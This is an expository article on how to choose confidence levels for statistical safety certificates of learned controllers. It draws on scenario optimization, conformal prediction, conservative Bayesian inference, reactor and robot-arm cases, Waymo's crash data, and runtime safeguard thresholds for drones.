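In *Verification of Neural Reachable Tubes via Scenario Optimization and Conformal Prediction*, Lin and Bansal (2023) set δ at 10^-16. When the aim is to avoid danger, a reachable tube is the set of starting states from which a system will end up in danger whatever it does. The computation needed to find one exactly grows exponentially with the number of state variables. Lin and Bansal instead used DeepReach, a tool that trains a neural network to score each state for safety and derives a policy from the scores. Because the network makes mistakes, some states with safe scores still lead to collisions.

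To measure these mistakes, they sampled states from the region that the network marked as safe and simulated the policy from each one. In a problem with three cars that had to steer around one another, 731 of 3,684,118 samples were unsafe, or 0.0198 percent. The binomial bound on the unsafe share is 0.021 percent at 90 percent confidence and only 0.027 percent at a confidence of 1 − 10^-16 (δ = 10^-16).

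The choice of ε had far more effect. An earlier method, which certified only regions with no failures in the sample, gave a safety level of 99.999 percent. Lin and Bansal accepted 99.974 percent instead, which enlarged the certified region by 45 percent. For a rocket that had to land while avoiding no-go zones, they could certify no region at ε = 0.01 percent until they retrained the network on simulated outcomes.

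Lin and Bansal also prove that split conformal prediction, the common form of the method, reduces to a scenario problem. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) finds that the two methods give identical estimates of reachable sets when the scenario method is allowed to discard some samples. Engineers are therefore unlikely to get more confidence from the same number of samples by switching methods.

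*Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) studies Markov decision processes, which are models where each action leads to the next state with a given probability. In one example, a drone carries a payload through a valley, and the probabilities depend on the weather. For each sampled day, a program computes whether some flight strategy would have at least a 90 percent chance of arriving safely. With 5,000 sampled days and uniformly distributed weather, such a strategy exists on at least 91.1 percent of days at 90 percent confidence. Raising the confidence to 99.99 percent lowers that bound only to 90.6 percent. The model has 900 uncertain parameters, but the required number of samples doesn't depend on how many there are.

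Badings and colleagues make the same point with a benchmark on circuits built from unreliable components. They used 25,000 samples to compute a lower bound on the share of parameter values that fail the specification. A bound of 0.733 had 97.5 percent confidence, and a bound of 0.73271 had 99.99 percent. Raising confidence loosens the bound only slightly, but this comparison understates the effect because the 97.5 percent is an average over ten repetitions with fresh samples. When they varied only the confidence level, the bound fell from 0.7364 at 90 percent to 0.7327 at 99.99 percent.

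That loss is still small, but keeping it small depends on having thousands of samples. In another of their examples, with only ten samples, all satisfactory, the lower bound on the satisfactory share drops from 79.4 percent at 90 percent confidence to 63.1 percent at 99 percent.

Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2025), in *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming*, use scenarios while tuning a controller. Bayesian optimisation tries one setting at a time and chooses the next using a Gaussian process fitted to the measured results. The safe version tries only settings that the model predicts will stay within the safety limits, so it needs a bound on how far noise can distort a measurement. Tokmak and colleagues get this bound by drawing random values from an assumed noise distribution and taking the largest. They set ε, the chance that the noise exceeds the bound,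 at 10 percent, and δ at 10^-3.

The limits have to be valid in every round of tuning, so round t gets an error rate of 6δ/(π²t²). These rates add up to at most δ however many rounds there are. For a single measured quantity, the first round takes 71 noise samples and the 200th takes 171. In a simulation of a Franka robot arm, 200 rounds produced no safety violations. But the high confidence applies to a loose bound, which allows the noise to exceed its limit 10 percent of the time, or in about 20 of the 200 rounds. A smaller δ would not lower that rate.

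### When each sample is a physical trial

In these applications a computer produces the samples. On hardware, showing that a finished policy fails at most 1 percent of the time takes 299 trials without a failure at 95 percent confidence and 1,375 at δ = 10^-6. If each trial takes five minutes, testing takes about 25 hours at 95 percent confidence and 115 hours at δ = 10^-6.

The required test length rises 4.6-fold here, whereas the data needed for the ten-variable design problem only about doubled. That problem required a fixed amount of data for its ten variables at any confidence level, so raising the confidence increased the total by a smaller factor. A test of a finished policy has no such fixed requirement, so its length is proportional to ln(1/δ).

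A team that can run 1,375 trials could also use them to aim for a lower failure limit. At 95 percent confidence, that many clean trials would support a bound of 0.22 percent instead of 1 percent. For a robot arm that will run thousands of times, the tighter bound is probably more useful. The longer test would also have a 75 percent chance of rejecting an arm that fails once in a thousand runs, compared with 26 percent for the shorter test.

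Easily generated samples can also hide a shortage of data. Zieglmeier and colleagues build their scenarios by redrawing from a stored list of the controller's past prediction errors, a method they tested on models of a Boeing 747 and a pair of water tanks. Redrawing takes almost no computation, but it adds no new observations of the system. More draws make the engineer surer about the list without reducing uncertainty about the aircraft, just as running more simulated rollouts doesn't correct a faulty simulator.

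### Accepting low confidence in each attempt

Even when scenarios are simulated, a solver needs a lot of computation to satisfy thousands of them at once. Calafiore's alternative, repetitive scenario design, uses fewer scenarios, so the resulting design may be bad. The engineer then tests the design on fresh samples and, if it fails, draws new scenarios and tries again.

Suppose each attempt has a 40 percent chance of producing a bad design, and the check never makes a mistake. The engineer needs 1.67 attempts on average to get a good design, and the chance that 23 attempts all fail is below one in a billion. A real check uses a finite sample and can pass a bad design, so the sample must be large enough to provide the confidence that the design step does not.

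In Calafiore's first example, an engineer chooses ten control inputs to steer an uncertain system towards a target. An eleventh variable caps the combined penalty for missing the target and using energy. Calafiore required ε = 0.5 percent and δ = 10^-12, which takes 10,440 scenarios in a single attempt. He used 2,000, which guarantees a good design only about 42 percent of the time. To accept a design, he required at most 220 violations in 63,000 fresh samples, or 0.35 percent. This threshold is stricter than the 0.5 percent limit to allow for chance.

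Over 100 runs, the procedure needed 1.27 attempts on average and never more than four. It took 224 seconds on average, compared with 2,790 seconds for the single large problem. Solving for 2,000 scenarios took about 173 seconds, while checking 63,000 samples took about three seconds. In a second example, a network of buffers with uncertain flows between them, the average time fell from 50 seconds to 6.4 seconds.

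Repetition is cheaper when

(expected attempts) × (time to solve + time to check) < time to solve the single large problem.

In the first example, the left side is 1.27 attempts × 176 seconds, or about 224 seconds. Calafiore's upper bound on the average number of attempts was 9.64, which would have taken about 1,700 seconds and still saved time. In the second example, the bound was 9.36 attempts, which would have taken about 49 seconds and saved almost no time. An engineer who cuts the number of scenarios too far will lose more time to failed attempts than the smaller problems save.

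Training a neural controller usually takes much longer than simulating it, so the same division of work suits learned policies. *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025) reports that checking on held-out samples can greatly reduce the data needed to estimate reachable sets, and that this works best when scenarios take little computation. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo apply a similar loop to neural policies in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment* (2026). They train on a set of scenarios, check the policy on new ones, add any failures to the training set, and retrain. Once a policy passes, they enlarge the range of starting states and repeat.

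The final region was 6 times as large as the mathematically certified one for a cart balancing a pole, and 224 times as large for a quadrotor. The statistical guarantee covers only the last policy that passed, and only within that policy's region.

Repeating a check raises the chance that an unsafe policy eventually passes. Suppose training keeps producing policies that fail 6 percent of the time. Each has a 2.6 percent chance of passing the 59-rollout test, so a team that retrains and retests 50 times has a 73 percent chance of certifying at least one. Very high confidence is worth the extra rollouts here. The team could divide a total δ of 10^-6 among its attempts using the rule that Tokmak and colleagues apply to rounds of tuning. For ε = 1 percent, the first check would then take 1,425 clean rollouts and the tenth 1,883, a modest increase in simulation.

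Repetitive design would lose its advantage on hardware. If every sample in Calafiore's first example were a physical trial, the procedure would use about 83,000 trials on average, compared with 10,440 for the single large design.

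## The case for deriving the level from the consequences of error

Near certainty takes little effort in a simulator, but on hardware every tenfold cut in δ requires more trials. Whether those trials are worth running depends on how much harm a mistaken certificate would do. If a robot arm performs worse than its certificate, a laboratory that uses it to pour ice loses little, but one that uses it to pour acid may injure a technician. If the consequences of error set the confidence level, the two laboratories will choose different levels, which they can find with a short calculation.

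### The break-even rule

Suppose an arm is either safe or unsafe, and the laboratory has to deploy it or refuse it. Deploying an unsafe arm costs C more than refusing it would have. Refusing a safe arm costs B more than deploying it. If q is the probability that the arm is unsafe, deployment has an expected loss of qC and refusal an expected loss of (1−q)B. Deployment is the better choice when

q < B / (B + C).

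If an unsafe arm would break $19,000 worth of glass before anyone withdrew it, and a refusal would cost $1,000 in technicians' wages, the laboratory should deploy the arm only when q is below one in twenty, meaning it is more than 95 percent sure that the arm is safe.

| Cost of wrongly deploying, as a multiple of the cost of wrongly refusing | Break-even probability of being unsafe | Required probability of being safe |
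|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 percent | 50 percent |
| 19 | 5 percent | 95 percent |
| 99 | 1 percent | 99 percent |
| 999 | 0.1 percent | 99.9 percent |
| 999,999 | 0.0001 percent | 99.9999 percent |

The rule can also be used to work out how bad an error would have to be to justify a conventional confidence level. A laboratory that requires 99.9 percent confidence before it lets an arm pour ice is acting as if spilling the ice were 999 times as bad as doing without the arm. Some researchers call for δ below 10^-8 when robots work near people. As a break-even probability, 10^-8 would mean that a failure is about 100 million times as bad as doing without the robot.

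Even where lives are at stake, the ratio can be low if the alternative is dangerous too. Suppose a driverless car would replace human drivers. A bad version would injure twice as many people as they do, and a good version a fifth as many. For every injury that human drivers cause, deploying a bad version adds one injury, and refusing a good version fails to prevent 0.8. The ratio is 1.25, so a regulator who counted only injuries could deploy at 56 percent confidence that the version is good. A real regulator would probably want more, because a bad crash does harm beyond its casualties. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American car insurers fund, notes that two infamous crashes were enough to reduce public confidence in automated vehicles.

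### Why a confidence level can't go into the rule

The q in the rule is a Bayesian probability, which a frequentist confidence level doesn't provide. In the earlier laboratory, where 900 of 1,000 policies were unsafe, about 30 percent of the policies that passed the 95 percent test were unsafe. With a cost ratio of 19, the rule allows only 5 percent.

To apply the rule, the tester multiplies the odds before the test by the strength of the evidence:

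(prior odds of being unsafe) × (chance that an unsafe policy passes / chance that a safe one passes) < B/C.

In that laboratory the unsafe policies fail 6 percent of the time and the safe ones 1 percent, so N clean rollouts are enough when 9 × (0.94/0.99)^N is below 1/19. That takes 100 rollouts, which is a frequentist test at 99.4 percent confidence for ε = 5 percent. In a better laboratory, where only 100 of the thousand policies are unsafe, the prior odds are 1/9 and the same calculation gives 15 rollouts, a test at 54 percent confidence. Errors have the same consequences in both laboratories, and both end up 95 percent sure that a policy that passes is safe, but neither should run the conventional 95 percent test.

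The confidence level therefore depends on both the consequences of error and how good the policy probably was before the test. Having to estimate the latter is the main weakness of the approach. It matters somewhat less because the test length depends on the logarithm of the cost ratio and of the prior odds. A tenfold mistake in either changes the length of this test by about 44 rollouts, so a laboratory that knows its costs only to the nearest power of ten still gets a usable answer. A harder problem is that the vendor bears most of the losses from a refusal, while the people around the arm bear most of the losses from a failure. A vendor that considered only its own losses would set the level too low, so the buyer or a regulator should supply C.

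### When the bound is wrong, how bad is the policy?

The break-even rule sorts policies into safe and unsafe, and treats all unsafe ones as equally harmful. But an arm that fails in 6 percent of its runs does far less damage than one that fails every time. If the damage is proportional to the number of failures, the owner needs to know the chance that the next run fails, averaged over the possible values of p. A 95 percent bound does not determine this average, because when the bound is wrong, p could be any value above it.

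Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, worked out the worst case. They had in mind systems that act only on demand, such as the one that shuts down a reactor, where p is the probability of failing when called upon. An expert believes that p is below y, with doubt x, and will say nothing more. The most pessimistic distribution that fits this belief puts probability 1−x on p being exactly y and probability x on the system failing every time. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

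(1−x)y + x = x + y − xy.

If the makers of the arm with 59 clean rollouts adopted "95 percent sure that p is below 5 percent" as their belief, the worst-case chance of failure on the next run would be 9.75 percent. Lowering the bound on p helps only a little at 95 percent confidence, because the remaining doubt alone contributes 5 percentage points, even if the bound is zero.

To meet a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, an expert who argues that the failure probability p is below 10^-4 needs 99.91 percent confidence in the argument. For a target of 10^-5, the expert needs more than 99.999 percent. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that real experts would ever express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

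The doubt x has to be smaller than the failure rate the owner will accept. This is a reason to choose very high confidence, separate from the fact that it requires few extra scenarios. It is also a reason to stop raising the confidence at some point. If an engineer sets ε at 1 percent and treats δ as the doubt, the worst-case chance of failure is 1.1 percent with δ at 0.1 percent and about 1 percent with δ at 10^-12. Once δ is down to 0.1 percent, extra scenarios would do more good in lowering ε.

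### What assessors believe

Few experts assume that a system is certain to fail if their claim about it is wrong, so Bloomfield and colleagues also modelled a more typical assessor. This assessor thinks the most likely probability of failure on demand is 0.003, but could be wrong by a large factor in either direction. The IEC 61508 standard sorts systems that act on demand into safety integrity levels. Level 2 covers failure probabilities between 0.001 and 0.01, and level 1 covers those between 0.01 and 0.1. The assessor's value is therefore near the middle of level 2 on a logarithmic scale.

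They described this uncertainty with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve. The average of such a distribution lies above its peak, because being wrong by a factor of ten on the high side adds much more to the average than the same factor on the low side takes away. If σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of p, then

log₁₀(average / peak) = 0.65 σ².

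As the spread widens with the peak held at 0.003, the average rises until it reaches 0.01. At that point the assessor is still 67 percent sure that the system belongs in level 2 or better, and 99.9 percent sure of level 1 or better. But the chance of failure on the next demand equals the average, so it is already that of a level 1 system. This result supports a habit that Bloomfield and colleagues had seen among safety assessors, who credit a system with level 1 when the evidence points to level 2. The standard requires 70 percent confidence in some hardware data and operating records, which in this model is barely enough to keep the average within level 2.

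In an experiment on how real assessors spread their doubt, 12 experts from several European countries judged one safety function from a nuclear case study. They gave estimates after a 20-minute presentation, after asking for more information, after seeing what the others had asked for, and after discussing the case. Three doubted the system and gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90 percent confident that it belonged in level 2 or better, but their beliefs implied a failure probability of 0.01, on the border between levels 1 and 2. With 12 people and one system whose true failure rate nobody knew, the experiment can't show whether the experts were right, but it does make the lopsided distribution plausible, which was its main purpose.

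British safety regulation requires operators to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a companion principle, that operators should also be "as confident as reasonably practicable" that they have met the target. The principle doesn't specify a confidence level, but it takes into account the cost of more evidence, which the break-even rule leaves out. For example, a laboratory that is 99 percent sure that an arm meets its safety target, and would lose $19,000 if it were wrong, has an expected loss of $190, so no further test of that arm can be worth more than $190 to it.

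The licensing of the Sizewell B reactor in England in the early 1990s came close to this kind of bargaining. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recount in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that the plant's safety case originally required its protection software to fail at most once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this with enough confidence. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 demands would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software, and the regulators accepted the weaker claim. Extensive testing after the plant was licensed supported that claim with high confidence. Nobody had said how confident the regulators needed to be, or how they dealt with the remaining doubt.

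### What successful operation rules out

The formula x + y − xy assumes that, if the expert is wrong, the system fails on every demand, and a single success refutes that assumption. Bishop and colleagues therefore looked for the worst case after the system has handled n demands without failing. The expert still states only that p is below y, with doubt x. Of all the prior distributions that fit this belief, their method, conservative Bayesian inference, uses the one that gives the highest chance of failure after those successes. Its advantage is that nobody has to invent a complete prior.

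The worst prior again has two points. It puts probability 1−x on y and probability x on some higher value z. Each success shifts weight from z to y. If w is the probability left on z after n successes, then

w / (1−w) = x / (1−x) × ((1−z) / (1−y))^n,

and the chance of failure on the next demand is y + w(z−y). The method picks the z that makes this chance largest. A system that nearly always fails is no longer a threat, since it would not have survived the demands, and one that hardly ever fails does little harm. After 50 successes, with y at 0.05 percent and x at 1 percent, the most damaging value of z is about 2 percent. A system that bad would get through 50 demands 36 percent of the time.

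The following figures from Bishop and colleagues, converted to percentages, all start from a belief that p is below 0.05 percent.

| Successful demands | Worst-case chance of failure, 90 percent prior confidence | 95 percent prior confidence | 99 percent prior confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 percent | 5.0 percent | 1.05 percent |
| 10 | 0.42 percent | 0.23 percent | 0.085 percent |
| 50 | 0.13 percent | 0.088 percent | 0.057 percent |
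| 1,000 | 0.054 percent | 0.052 percent | 0.050 percent |

Before any operation, an expert with this belief would need 99.95 percent confidence to meet a target of one failure in 1,000. After 50 successful demands, 95 percent is enough. The reply therefore works against the 5 percent floor, as long as the demands represent real use and someone would have noticed any failure.

Most of the bound's strength still comes from the expert. Alone, 50 clean demands support a bound of only 5.8 percent at 95 percent confidence, about a hundred times weaker than the 0.05 percent the expert started with. The demands rule out gross errors in the expert's judgement but can't show that it is right. The method also never gives a bound below y, however long the system runs, unless the expert assigns some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think an expert could reasonably do so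 for a very simple design with some formal verification. There is little reason to do so for a neural network, though there might be for a simple emergency stop alongside it.

### A worked case from road testing

The safety of driverless cars is hard to demonstrate because fatal crashes, the failures that matter most, are so rare. The death rate for human drivers in the United States was 1.09 per 100 million miles in 2013. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that a driverless fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95 percent confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers. This is the zero-failure rule with miles in place of rollouts, since 3 divided by 1.09 × 10^-8 is about 275 million.

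Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied conservative Bayesian inference to the same problem. They suppose that a company designs its car to be 100 times safer than human drivers, and that it has a confidence θ, before any road test, that it has succeeded. In the worst case, a successful design only just meets the goal g, and an unsuccessful one is only just worse than the human rate h. After n miles without a death, the odds that the car is at least as safe as human drivers are

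θ/(1−θ) × e^((h−g)n).

To be 95 percent sure, the company needs these odds to reach 19 to 1. If θ is 90 percent, the odds start at 9 to 1 and the company needs 69 million miles. If θ is 10 percent, the odds start at 1 to 9 and the company needs 476 million miles. The table also covers an even prior and a second level, computed with the same formulas.

| Required level | RAND's method, no prior | θ = 90 percent | θ = 50 percent | θ = 10 percent |
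|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 percent | 275 million miles | 69 million | 273 million | 476 million |
| 99.9 percent | 634 million miles | 436 million | 640 million | 844 million |

A company that starts with even odds needs almost the same mileage as under RAND's method. A company that was already 95 percent sure would need no road test, which shows how heavily the method depends on θ. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), a longer treatment of the same method, suggests deriving θ from simulation, from verification of the car's separate safety systems, and above all from how many similar systems that engineers had judged free of safety faults turned out to be so. Learned driving has little such history. It would take very strong evidence to be 90 percent sure, before the first mile, that a car is 100 times safer than a human driver.

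One death changes the figures drastically. Suppose one death has occurred and the company wants to claim at most 4.12 deaths per billion miles at 95 percent confidence. It needs 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior, but 3.88 billion with the conservative method and θ at 90 percent. The worst-case prior now assigns the 90 percent probability to a nearly perfect car, with one death in 10^15 miles. A death is almost impossible for such a car, so the company's optimism counts against its claim.

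Evidence from one place also only partly carries over to another. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026) gives an example in which an assessor starts out 80 percent confident in a vehicle and 90 percent confident that its new area is no more dangerous than its old one. After 200 clean scenarios in the new area, the conservative confidence is 84.4 percent if the vehicle has no earlier record, and 89.9 percent if it has 1,000 clean scenarios from the old area. Further scenarios from the old area barely raise this confidence, because they can't show how the two areas compare.

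### From a mission to a single decision

The consequences of error usually depend on what happens over a whole period of use, such as a journey or a working day, while a controller's safety figure often covers only a few seconds. If a controller stays safe in each 10-second window with probability 0.999, and the windows are independent, it stays safe for a full hour of 360 windows with probability 0.999^360, or about 0.70. It will therefore fail at some point in about 30 percent of hours.

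Clustering of failures in the same hours would improve the figure, and at most 36 percent of hours can contain a failure. But a designer who wants 99.9 percent safety over the hour, without relying on clustering, can allow each window only 1/360 of the hourly failure probability, or about 2.8 in a million. Demonstrating this at 95 percent confidence takes about 1.08 million windows without a failure, or 2,995 hours. Testing the hourly figure directly takes the same number of failure-free hours, so dividing the test into windows doesn't reduce the testing time.

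Doubt about a failure bound doesn't compound over runs the way failure risk does. Suppose an expert is 95 percent sure that an arm's failure probability is below 0.01 percent per run, and the arm will make 1,000 runs. The expert is unsure about one arm, so the bound either holds for all of its runs or is wrong for all of them. The chance of surviving all 1,000 is therefore at least 0.95 × 0.9999^1000, or 86 percent. Bishop and colleagues warn against taking the worst-case chance of failure on the next run, 5.01 percent, and treating it as an independent risk on every run. That gives a survival chance of 0.9499^1000, which is practically zero and too cautious to be useful.

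An owner can therefore divide the risk allowed by a mission target into two parts. To be 99 percent sure of 1,000 runs without a failure, the owner could allow a 0.5 percent chance that the bound is wrong and a 0.5 percent chance of a failure even if the bound holds. The arm then needs a bound of 5 in a million per run, and the owner must be 99.5 percent confident in that bound.

Some controllers make the decision again and again during a run. They track a run-time safety confidence, λ, which is the current probability that the model behind the safety guarantee is right at the present state, and hand over to a backup controller when λ drops below an intervention threshold, λ0. The break-even rule gives

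λ0 = C / (B + C),

where C is now the cost of wrongly carrying on through the next window and B is the cost of an unnecessary handover. If a handover only slows the arm for a moment, B is tiny and λ0 should be close to 1. A ratio of 999 gives a threshold of 0.999, but a controller that ran at that threshold for an hour could be exposed to the 30 percent risk above. If the owner also has a target for the hour, the threshold has to follow from the target, and for 99.9 percent it would be 99.99972 percent per window.

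### Failure rates too low to test

When the consequences of failure are grave enough, the required failure rate is too low to verify by testing. Bishop and colleagues mention a requirement of 10^-9 failures per hour for some flight-critical electronics in airliners, and of 10^-12 for some railway signalling. Showing 10^-9 at 95 percent confidence takes three billion hours without a failure, about 340,000 years for a single unit. At 50 percent confidence, it would still take 79,000 years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in 1993 that nobody could measure such rates for life-critical software, and Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year.

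Littlewood and Strigini also gave a rule of thumb that, without other evidence, a system that has run for some time without failing has about an even chance of running for the same time again without failing. For the arm with 59 clean rollouts and a uniform prior, the chance of 59 more is 60/119, or 50.4 percent. A test of a few thousand runs can't assure the owner of a good chance of a million runs without an accident. That assurance has to come from somewhere else, such as a verified backup or a limit on the damage the arm can do.

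Road deaths are an intermediate case between the arm and the airliner. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles. *CUBICS* (2026), which presents a method for estimating how a car's perception system performs in different situations, still assumes that mileage alone is an impractical way to show how rare the rarest failures are. However, one fleet has now driven almost 275 million miles.

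### Evidence from a driverless fleet

Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had driven 271.3 million miles in five American urban areas by the end of June 2026. They had 0.01 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles, whoever was at fault, compared with the company's benchmark of 0.21 for human drivers in the same places. Waymo puts the reduction at 94.8 percent, or 55 fewer crashes, which implies that its taxis had 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had 58.

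Waymo uses an exact Poisson method for its 95 percent intervals, the counterpart of Clopper-Pearson for events per mile. For three crashes in that distance, the interval is 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles. The one-sided upper bound is 0.029 at 95 percent confidence, 0.048 at 99.9 percent and 0.079 at a δ of one in a million. All three are well below the human benchmark of 0.21, so the choice of level makes no difference to this comparison. The result would fail at 95 percent confidence only if the benchmark overstated the human rate more than sevenfold.

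For deaths alone, the confidence level matters a great deal. At the human fatality rate that RAND used, about three deaths would be expected in 271 million miles. *Data*, a report on the Arizona news site Tucson.com, describes one in September 2025, when a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and was hit by another vehicle. If that was the only death, a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have one death or none 21 percent of the time. The record would then support, at 79 percent confidence but not at 95, the claim that Waymo's fleet is at least as safe as human drivers. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that the company has not driven far enough to report fatal crashes separately.

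With one death, the fleet would need about 435 million miles in total for 95 percent confidence and about 850 million for 99.9 percent. It added 50 million miles in the latest quarter. At that pace and with no further death, it would reach 95 percent confidence in less than a year and 99.9 percent in about three years. These estimates are rough because the RAND rate covers the whole country, including motorways, while Waymo's comparison excludes them.

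They also treat the fleet as one unchanging policy, although Waymo keeps releasing new software. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* accepts a constant failure rate as a first approximation if a separate, stable safety system prevents most accidents, but not after a major redesign. A buyer of the current version can't be sure how many of the 271 million miles apply to it.

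An independent study by IIHS found a smaller but still large advantage for Waymo's cars. According to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026), they had 1.28 crashes per million miles over roughly 50 million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Clubic reports that their crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than human drivers', so an average over several cities can hide a city where the cars have no advantage.

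Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' argument that comparing new cars full of sensors with an average fleet, with its old cars and distracted drivers, mostly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. This objection matters for judging whether the learned driving is good, but existing traffic is the right comparison for a city deciding whether to admit the taxis, because that is the traffic they would join. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, considers the present reporting system inadequate for monitoring a large expansion, and his institute points out that no national rule requires companies to report their mileage. Without the mileage, nobody can compute a failure rate for the other fleets.

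Waymo could collect this evidence only by deploying the cars. The company decides whether a version is safe enough before release, using a structured argument called a safety case, and treats the mileage as a later check. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a way to join the two steps, which Peter Bishop and others call "confidence bootstrapping". The operator starts with a small deployment and uses conservative Bayesian inference to compute the chance of operating without a failure for the next limited period. Each safe period raises that chance and justifies a larger deployment, which keeps the fleet small while its safety is most uncertain.

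## The case for low confidence when a policy is tested in unsafe conditions

A stress test, unlike a small first deployment, deliberately puts a policy in conditions harsher than those in which it has been shown to be safe. To find out how a drone's learned controller behaves in a gale, engineers have to fly it in one. If a safeguard switches to a backup controller whenever confidence in the safety model drops below 99.9 percent, the backup will probably take over in the first strong gusts, and the engineers will learn little about how the learned controller handles a gale. The argument for low confidence is that the threshold should be much lower during such a test, so that the learned policy is still flying the drone in the conditions the engineers want to study.

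### Two confidence levels in one test

This argument applies to the intervention threshold λ0, which determines when the policy has to give up control, and not to the confidence level 1−δ at which the tester reports the results. Lowering λ0 from 0.999 to 0.5 lets the policy fly further into bad conditions and puts the drone at greater risk. The reporting level doesn't affect the flight, so lowering it from 95 to 50 percent only makes the same record look better. A tester can fly with a low threshold and still report at 95 or 99.9 percent.

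A high threshold can even loosen the reported bound on the learned policy. Suppose a drone makes 60 flights in strong wind. It crashes in three of them, and the backup takes over in 20 others, which all end safely. For the policy and backup together, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure probability is 12.4 percent. For the learned policy alone, nobody knows how many of the 20 flights would have ended in a crash. A cautious tester has to count them all as failures, which raises the bound to about 50 percent. Changing δ can't replace the missing evidence of what the policy would have done without the backup.

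### How the safeguard decides when to take over

*A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) describes a safeguard that works with any learning method. It starts from an approximate model of how the robot moves. Everything the model leaves out, such as wind, is treated as an unknown disturbance d(x) that depends on the robot's state x. For a drone flying up and down, x is its altitude and vertical speed, and d(x) is an extra acceleration.

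The framework fits a Gaussian process to the gaps between predicted and measured motion. If σ is the standard deviation of its estimate at a given state, the safety analysis assumes that d(x) lies within

mean ± zσ,

where z is chosen so that the interval contains d(x) with probability p. For p = 0.95, z is 1.96.

The next step treats safety as a game against the worst disturbance within those bounds. Solving this game gives each state x a safety value V(x), the smallest margin from failure the robot will ever have if it always takes the safest action. The safe set is the set of states where V(x) is zero or more. The learned policy may take any action inside this set, and a safe controller takes over at the edge.

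All of this depends on the bounds being right, and recalculating them can take seconds or minutes. In the meantime, the safeguard updates the Gaussian process with each new measurement and computes λ(x), the current probability that d(x) at the present state lies within the old bounds. The learned policy keeps control only while

V(x) > 0 and λ(x) > λ0.

Just after a recalculation, λ equals p everywhere, so the threshold λ0 must be lower than p. A tester who wants a threshold of 0.999 must first raise p above 0.999.

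Raising p widens the bounds and shrinks the safe set. Suppose a drone is descending at 2 metres per second, full thrust can slow it at 5 m/s² in still air, and the disturbance has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1 m/s². With p at 0.95, the safeguard must allow for a downward push of 1.96 m/s². That leaves 3.04 m/s² for braking, so the drone needs 0.66 metres to stop. With p at 0.999, it needs 1.17 metres. With p at 0.9999999, the assumed push is stronger than the drone's braking, so the safe set is empty. A tester who wants to study fast descents close to the ground therefore has to keep p moderate as well as lower λ0.

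The threshold λ0 sets how far the evidence may drift from the model before the safe controller takes over. If the threshold is close to p, small deviations trigger a takeover, but if it is low, the disturbance is more likely to have left its bounds by the time the safe controller acts. The safe controller relies on those same bounds, and Fisac and colleagues prove only that it will maintain or increase the safety value at the present moment with probability at least λ. With a threshold of 0.5, the policy may hand over control when that guaranteed probability is no higher than 0.5.

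The real odds may be better, since a disturbance outside the bounds could push the drone away from the ground. But a tester who lowers λ0 still can't count on the safe controller to catch the drone, and needs something else that will.

λ describes a single state at a single moment, so a threshold of 0.9 doesn't mean a 90 percent chance of a safe flight. Fisac and colleagues define a global version that gives a lower bound on the probability of staying safe for all time. Computing it requires the joint probability that the model is right at many states, and the numerical methods they cite can handle only about 25 points at once. They used the local version in their flights.

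### A shift in the wind

Suppose the Gaussian process predicts a disturbance of zero with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s². With p at 0.95, the bounds are ±0.98 m/s². Then the wind rises, and new measurements move the estimated mean to m. If the standard deviation stays the same,

λ = Φ((0.98 − m)/0.5) − Φ((−0.98 − m)/0.5),

where Φ(y) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below y. A shift of one standard deviation, to 0.5 m/s², gives Φ(0.96) − Φ(−2.96), or about 0.83. A shift of two gives about 0.48.

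| Shift in the estimate | λ | λ0 = 0.9 | λ0 = 0.8 | λ0 = 0.5 | λ0 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.95 | policy | policy | policy | policy |
| 0.5 σ | 0.92 | policy | policy | policy | policy |
| 1 σ | 0.83 | safe controller | policy | policy | policy |
| 1.5 σ | 0.68 | safe controller | safe controller | policy | policy |
| 2 σ | 0.48 | safe controller | safe controller | safe controller | policy |
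| 3 σ | 0.15 | safe controller | safe controller | safe controller | safe controller |

At a threshold of 0.9, the learned policy loses control once the estimate has moved by 0.33 m/s². At 0.5, it keeps control until the estimate reaches the edge of the bounds, at 0.98 m/s².

For a threshold of 0.999, the tester could raise p to 0.9999, which roughly doubles the width of the bounds. This would restrict the test, because the policy would lose control after a shift of only 0.40 m/s² and would have a smaller safe set to fly in.

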